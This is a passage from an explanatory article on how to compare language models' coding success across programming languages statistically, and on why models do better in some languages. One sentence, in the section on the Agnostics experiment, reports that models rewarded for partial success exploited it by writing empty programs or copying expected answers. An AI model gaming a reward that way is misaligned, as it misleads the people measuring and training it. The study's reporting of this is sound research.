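The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the languages share their problems, the term in the middle shrinks as the correlation between their results grows. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5:

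| Success rates | Unrelated problems | Same problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 47% | 4,350 | 2,180 |
| 24% and 21% | 3,040 | 1,520 |
| 95% and 92% | 1,060 | 540 |

LeetCode had 1,978 algorithm problems in 2023, so even a study that used all of them would have fallen short of the 2,180 in the first row. With 351 problems and success rates near 22%, the smallest gap that an unpaired test could reliably detect is about 9 percentage points, roughly the gap between Python and C. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many problems, because the formula squares the gap.

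Collecting several answers per problem can reduce the number of problems needed. In Miller's example, problems are spread evenly from those the model never solves to those it always solves. Two answers per problem cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The gain is often larger when the languages are tested on the same problems, because pairing the results by problem already removes much of the variation due to the choice of problems. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per problem to find a significant difference. Either pairing or averaging over several answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

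Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those numbers account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to the same 500 tasks and not to software repairs in general.

Calculators can also lead users to test too few problems. Kotawala compared success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 shared problems. Three common tools and formulas lead to 515 if the user takes the number for unrelated groups and multiplies it by 0.7 to allow for the correlation. This shortcut leaves out the variance of one of the two scores.

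### A regression with an intercept for each problem

McNemar's test handles two languages and a yes-or-no result. Wu and colleagues had four languages and wanted to compare token counts, so they used a mixed-effects regression, which they fitted separately for each of their five models:

log(output tokens) = baseline + language + problem + remainder

The language term is zero for Python, so the other languages' coefficients measure differences from Python. The problem term, called a random intercept, raises or lowers the prediction for a problem by the same amount in all four languages. The regression treats the 100 problem terms as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

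The logarithm turns differences into ratios. The coefficient for Java is about 0.26 for GPT-5.5. Raising *e*, the base of natural logarithms, to that power gives 1.30, so GPT-5.5 uses an estimated 1.30 times as many tokens in Java as in Python on the same problem. A problem that takes 600 tokens in Python should take about 780 in Java, and one that takes 6,000 should take about 7,800. The 95% confidence interval is 1.18 to 1.43, which excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

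The intraclass correlation shows how much the problems matter:

intraclass correlation = problem variance / (problem variance + remainder variance)

For GPT-5.5, the fraction is 0.94. After the regression accounts for language, 94% of the remaining variation in log tokens is between problems and 6% is between runs on the same problem. Neither percentage includes the variation explained by language.

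With a correlation this high, the problem terms make the estimates much more precise. If the regression had treated all the runs as unrelated, the standard error would have been about four times as large. The interval for Java would then have been roughly 0.9 to 1.9, and the difference from Python would not have been significant.

The regression can't separate ordinary variation between runs from cases where one problem is unusually awkward in one language, because each agent attempted each problem only once per language. Repeated runs would separate the two. When a run hit the time or turn limit, Wu and colleagues counted only the tokens used up to then, although the agent might have needed many more. With Gemma, 51 of the 100 OCaml runs ended this way, compared with 18 in Python, so its ratio of 1.44 for OCaml is probably too low. For GPT-5.5 the numbers were 9 and 7, so the limits should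 hardly affect its ratio.

Researchers can use the same regression for success and failure by replacing log tokens with the log odds of success. Exponentiating the coefficients then gives odds ratios. But no such regression can separate the effect of language from problem difficulty if each language was tested on different problems, as in the example where an uneven mix of easy and hard problems created a 24-point gap.

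### Comparing many pairs of languages

Five languages form ten pairs. If there were no real differences and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be 40%. Ivanova and colleagues tested twelve languages, which form 66 pairs. With 24 sets of results, that makes 1,584 possible comparisons. If there were no real differences, about 79 of them would have p-values below 5% by chance.

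Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For the ten pairs on the newer LeetCode problems, the unpaired calculation gives these lowest p-values:

| Pair | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and C | 0.004 | 0.0050 | yes |
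| JavaScript and C | 0.016 | 0.0056 | no |
| Java and C | 0.10 | 0.0063 | no |

The difference between JavaScript and C would be significant if it were the only one tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between Python and C remains significant. On the older problems, the differences between C and all four other languages remain significant after the correction, with z values of about 6 or more.

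The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers could have reported. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that applies it to all pairs automatically, so users can't correct only for the pairs they choose to show. Researchers make the same mistake less obviously when they pick the best and worst languages after seeing the scores and test only that pair.

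### When the model solves nearly everything

Problems that a model always solves or never solves can't show whether it writes better code in one language than in another. Of the 18 problems that ChatGPT attempted repeatedly, it solved one on every try in every language and never solved four, so only 13 could show a difference.

GPT-5.5 is close to this ceiling. It solved all 100 problems in Python and 97 in OCaml, so it solved three problems only in Python and none only in OCaml. If it were equally good in both languages, three such differences would all be in the same direction 25% of the time. The p-value falls below 5% only when there are at least six differences, all in the same direction. Because GPT-5.5 solved every problem in Python, the gap would have been significant only if it had solved 94 or fewer in OCaml. In 2023, the hardest of the newer LeetCode problems left little room for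 a difference between languages for the opposite reason, because ChatGPT solved almost none of them.

The usual formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. At 100% it gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. Yet a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still get a perfect score on 100 problems about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Ratios also become unstable, since a difference of only two failures, three against one, triples the failure count, and the odds of success at 100% are infinite.

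If ChatGPT solves nearly every problem in every language, researchers can't tell from the pass rates whether it does better in some languages than in others. They can fix this by using harder problems, provided they choose them before seeing how the languages compare. They can also use a measure that still varies, such as the number of tokens.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Check that every language had the same problems. If not, look for evidence that the sets were equally difficult before reading anything into the scores.
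2. Find the number of problems, not the number of programs. For scores near 50%, an unpaired gap has to be about 14 points to be significant with 100 problems, and about 7 points with 400.
3. Look for results by problem, or for the number solved in only one of two languages. Either makes a paired test possible.
4. Find out how many times the model tried each problem, at what temperature, and whether the error bars cover the choice of problems or only the variation between runs.
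5. Work out the gap in points and as an odds ratio. Be wary of a conclusion that holds on only one of them.
6. Count all the pairs of languages and all the models, including those the text doesn't discuss.
7. If the scores are close to 0% or 100%, count the individual problems behind the gap.
8. For a very large gap, read some of the failed programs, because a broken test harness can pass every statistical test.

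## Why a model may do better in one language

ChatGPT solved so many more of the 2023 LeetCode problems in Python than in C that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a significance test doesn't identify the cause. It could be the amount of training code in each language, later training, features of the languages themselves, or skills that carry over from one language to another. OpenAI hasn't published the mix of code it uses to train ChatGPT, so most experiments that vary one of these factors at a time use small open models.

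### The amount of training code

The Stack v2 is the largest public collection of code for training language models. Wu and colleagues report that, without duplicates, it has around 200 GB each of Java and Python, but only 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. They assume that companies' private collections have a similar mix. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) puts Julia and Fortran at about 2 GB each.

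These sizes fit some of the results. Strong models do about as well in Java as in Python, and all five models that Wu and colleagues tested used more tokens in OCaml than in Python. But in the twelve-language test by Ivanova and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B solved 70.5% of the problems in Rust and 71.1% in Python, although the public collection has about 17 times as much Python as Rust.

JavaScript also doesn't fit the idea that more training code means better results. It makes up 17% of The Stack v2, compared with 3.6% for Python, yet the models in that test averaged about 13 points lower in JavaScript than in Python. These shares must count the code differently from the sizes above, since Java's share is more than twice Python's. Volume doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT did worst in C in 2023 either, since programmers have been publishing C code for decades. The kind of code may matter more,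 because much public C is written for operating systems and devices and looks little like an answer to a LeetCode problem.

A fair test would train models on the same tasks in every language, as Buscemi proposed in 2023. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, came close to this. They trained 420 small models from scratch, each on one of seven languages, using equivalent programs and the same token budgets. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, and fitted a formula for each language:

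loss = (*N*₀ / *N*)^α + (*D*₀ / *D*)^β + floor

*N* is the size of the model and *D* is the number of training tokens. *N*₀, *D*₀ and the exponents α and β are constants for each language, and the floor is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. Python had the highest floor, so it was the hardest language to predict. C# had the lowest, followed by Java and Rust. Python also had the largest exponents, so it gained the most from bigger models and more data, while Rust levelled off sooner. That might help explain how a model can do well in Rust with so little training code.

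However, a model doesn't necessarily write better programs in a language that is easier to predict. Java has many stock phrases, such as `public static void main`, which lower the average loss without making the algorithm any easier. Yang and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on equivalent programs in all seven languages and tested it on translated HumanEval problems. It solved 37% in C# but only 15% in Java, though both are highly predictable. It solved 34% in Python, 36% in JavaScript and 40% in TypeScript, scores too close to rank with about 160 problems per language. Python had no large lead when the training programs matched, which suggests that its usual lead over JavaScript comes more from training than from the language.

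### Whether ChatGPT is better at Julia

If the quality of training code matters more than its quantity, ChatGPT could write better code in a small language with expert users than in Python. Stochastic Lifestyle's *ChatGPT performs better on Julia than Python (and R)*, a blog post by the maintainer of Julia's differential-equation libraries, makes this argument. Its main evidence is Buscemi's 2023 experiment, in which Julia had the highest success rate of the ten languages tested.

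The post gives two explanations. One is that the Python code in ChatGPT's training data includes a lot of beginners' homework, while more of the Julia code comes from experts. When its author asked ChatGPT for differential-equation code, the Julia answers resembled his own tutorials, but the Python answers sometimes used unsuitable methods. The other is that Julia is more consistent. In Julia, `zeros(2, 2)` makes a two-by-two table of zeros and `rand(2, 2)` makes one of random numbers. In Python's NumPy library, the equivalents are `np.zeros((2, 2))` and `np.random.rand(2, 2)`, and only the first has double parentheses.

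Buscemi's data support this only weakly. They cover only GPT-3.5, and they show whether its programs ran, not whether the answers were right. The ban on importing libraries probably also favoured Julia, which has built-in matrices, while Python programmers normally import NumPy for them. Julia and R were the only languages in which ChatGPT did better on data science than on the other three kinds of task in the experiment, and R has built-in matrices too.

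Buscemi's evidence about the amount of training data is no better, because he relied on ChatGPT to name the languages it had trained on most. A 2025 update to the blog post cites another benchmark, apparently the Tencent one behind the Elixir claim, which used different problems in each language.

A comparison with R gives the argument some support. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 51% of the translated HumanEval problems in Julia and 36% in R. Yet The Stack v2 has more than three times as much R as Julia. Something other than the amount of code must have helped Julia or hurt R, but this doesn't show that models write better Julia than Python.

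### Later training in Python

After training a model on a large body of general text and code, developers usually train it further on worked solutions, or let it attempt tasks and reward its successes. If most of this later training is in Python, the model may learn to solve harder problems mainly in Python.

Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust on the same problems, a gap that Ivanova and colleagues attribute to a lack of training in several languages. The amount of public code can't easily explain it, because the model scored 10.8% in JavaScript and 29.9% in C#, which has less public code. A related Nvidia model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, scored 56.0% in Python and 1.1% in Rust. It shares part of its name with OpenCodeReasoning, a training set that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe as having about 600,000 problems with Python solutions.

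Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model the same size as Nemotron that answers without long reasoning, scored 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. If Nemotron had similar abilities before its later training, that training more than doubled its Python score and reduced its Rust score to almost nothing. But these are different models, and confirming the effect would require scores from the same model before and after the training.

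Nemotron's average scores may also understate its ability in the other languages. It solved 46% of the JavaScript problems and 18% of the Rust problems at least once in ten tries. A model trained so heavily on Python might often write Python when asked for another language, or fail to follow the required format. Checking its failed programs would show how often this happened.

### An experiment with extra practice

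Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured the same models before and after further training. Their method, Agnostics, can train a model in almost any programming language because it checks only what a program prints for a given input. To add a language, a researcher writes a short file specifying how to install it and run a program, and a few instructions for the prompt.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts itself to make successful attempts more likely. For each problem, the model writes 32 programs. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. The software then calculates how much better or worse each program did than the rest of its group:

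advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 32 programs pass, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each passing program then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failing one about −0.4. This makes the model more likely to write programs like the four that passed. If all 32 fail, the model learns nothing from them, because none did better than the others.

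This was nearly always the case in Fortran at first. Before training, only 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's Fortran programs passed, so fewer than 3% of the groups would have contained a success. To help the model start learning, the researchers showed OpenAI's o3 some faulty programs, had o3 write advice about Fortran, and added that advice to the training prompts. Over the whole training run, 6.64% of the programs passed. The researchers also tried rewarding partial success, but the models learned to exploit this by writing empty programs or copying the expected answers into their code.

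Each model trained on 5,369 contest problems in a single language. The researchers then tested it in that language on 499 other contest problems, without the added advice:

| Share solved (%) | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B before | 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 25 | 25 | 19 | 7 | 17 |

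A low score in a scarce language doesn't have to be permanent, since further training can raise it without any change to the initial training. After the further training, both models did better in Fortran than Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 6% of the problems. Practice also worked better than imitating a different model's solutions. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B on nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose only to 3%.

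Some of the gain may come from practising contest problems, whatever the language. On the translated HumanEval problems, Qwen3-4B's scores rose by only 3 points in Lua and Julia and 7 in R. Comparing it with a model that practised the same problems in Python would show how much of the gain was specific to the language.

The errors suggest that much of it was. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because they are easier to identify in programs with fewer basic mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the errors, so these figures are approximate.

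### Compilers and types

A strict compiler can lower a model's score by rejecting programs that would otherwise have passed, such as one with a misspelt variable name in a part that the tests never reach. More often, the program would have failed anyway, and the compiler only changes how it fails. Suppose a program has to print half of 6 as a whole number. A model might write this in Java:

```java
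int half = sum / 2.0;
```

If Java code stores the result of dividing by 2.0 in an integer variable, the compiler rejects the line with the message "possible lossy conversion from double to int", because the result is a decimal. The Python line `half = total / 2` runs but prints `3.0` instead of the `3` needed to pass the test. With a single try, the model fails in both languages. An agent that can revise its code gets more help in Java, where the message identifies the faulty line before any test has run.

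An error message only helps a model that can interpret it. Wu and colleagues found that in 60% of the cases where Gemma finally got an OCaml program to pass every test, it had just fixed a specific error it had identified. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), an experiment that gave 16 models access to a compiler, warns that some error messages are misleading about the real cause.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, tested directly how much type errors matter. They used TypeScript, and checked each token as the model produced it. If no ending could give the program valid types, the software rejected the token and the model had to choose another. In one example, a model had written this much of a function:

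```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` takes text, but `num` is a number. Without the check, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. With the check, the model added `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

Type errors caused 94% of the compile errors in the unconstrained programs, and syntax errors caused the other 6%. When models wrote or translated programs, the check removed more than half of the compile errors but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5%. A model that solved 50% of the problems without the check would solve about 52% or 53% with it. Many of the programs that now compiled must still have given wrong answers. The check helped more when models repaired code that didn't compile, raising the number of correct repairs by 37% on average.

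These results make it unlikely that type errors explain most of the gap between a typed language and Python, at least for the models tested, which had 2 to 34 billion parameters. But the experiment didn't compare TypeScript with an untyped language.

There is some evidence that types help agents in everyday work. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) is a case study of a switch from Claude Opus to a GLM model running on local hardware. The study counted how many commits, or saved sets of changes, were fixes:

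| Share of commits that were fixes | With Claude Opus | With GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 48.4% | 86.8% |
| TypeScript | 41.7% | 63.3% |

According to the study, TypeScript's compiler caught many of GLM's mistakes while the agent was still working, so they never needed a separate fix. This is plausible, and the rise is larger in Python whether measured in points or in odds. But the tasks were not the same in both languages, and the Python ones may have been harder. Extra checks can also slow an agent down, as they did when Endoh had Claude write Python with a strict type checker.

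### Memory, length and similar languages

No comparable experiment seems to have isolated the effect of manual memory management, an obvious possible cause of errors in C. Researchers could test it by asking a model to write the same programs in C++ with and without the language's ready-made containers. This would change how the programs handle memory but keep the compiler and most of the syntax the same.

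Program length could matter because a longer program has more places for a mistake. In Endoh's experiment, Claude's small version of Git averaged 235 lines in Python and 517 in C. If each line had a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, 79% of the Python programs would have none, compared with 60% of the C programs. Claude passed every stage in both languages, so it either made fatal mistakes far less often than this or fixed them as it went.

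Similar languages can also confuse a model, as when ChatGPT used C++ headers in C programs. But similarity may help during training. Yang and colleagues trained models on 128 billion tokens of one language, made up of the same 64 billion used twice, then tried replacing the repeated tokens with another language. They report that six of the seven languages gained from the mixture, that the Java model gained most from C#, which closely resembles it, and that Python gained only from Java. But this result needs checking, because the losses in the paper's table don't match those in its text.

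### Solving the problem in Python first

Skill in one language can help a model with another. The model may learn connections between languages during training, or an agent may use a language it knows well while working in another.

Yang and colleagues found signs of the first when they reordered their training data to put each program next to its translation. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15% to 32% in Java but fell from 34% to 26% in Python. Its average over five languages rose by little more than a point, so the reordering mostly changed which languages it was good at.

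The agents that Wu and colleagues tested often developed and tested ideas in Python when the task called for another language. On one OCaml problem, Qwen spent 12 turns writing and testing a Python solution before translating any of it. On a Rust problem, GLM spent 11 turns testing ideas in Python, and its first Rust program worked.

Wu and colleagues didn't forbid this, so their results don't show how much it helped. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) forbade something similar in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave agents 80 short problems in each of four languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. One was Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character. For example, `+` adds 1 to the current memory cell, and `.` prints the character whose code is in that cell.

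The best agents avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. They wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code, a simple case of which would be:

```python
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

The result is a Brainfuck program of 65 plus signs and a full stop, which prints the letter A. The Python program produces the final code itself, so this isn't quite translation. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six hidden tests.

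When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the scores collapsed. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | By hand | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 64 | 63 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 79 | 77 | 79 |

Models solve nearly all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty was in writing Brainfuck rather than in finding an algorithm. A written description of the strategy wasn't enough for weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also had a library of Python helper functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

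Brainfuck is an extreme case, and an agent has much less reason to use Python to generate C or Java. Banning Python while agents work in OCaml or C would show how much they depend on it for those languages.

### Causes that occur together

Agnostics provides the clearest evidence of a cause, because it changed a model's later training and left its initial training alone. None of the experiments did this with ChatGPT or with C. ChatGPT's poor score in C in 2023 could have had several causes. C requires manual memory management, its compiler is strict, and ChatGPT could have confused it with a closely related language. ChatGPT may also have had little later practice in C, since the best-known sets of practice problems were in Python. The LeetCode results can't show how much each of these contributed.

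Python has plenty of public code, a large share of the training problems and a short way to read input, so the effects of these advantages are hard to tell apart. Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of the language by giving one open model equal practice in Python and C, on the same problems, and testing it in both before and after. If the gap closed, a lack of practice would be the likely cause. If C still lagged, the language itself or the way the test presents problems in C would be a better explanation.
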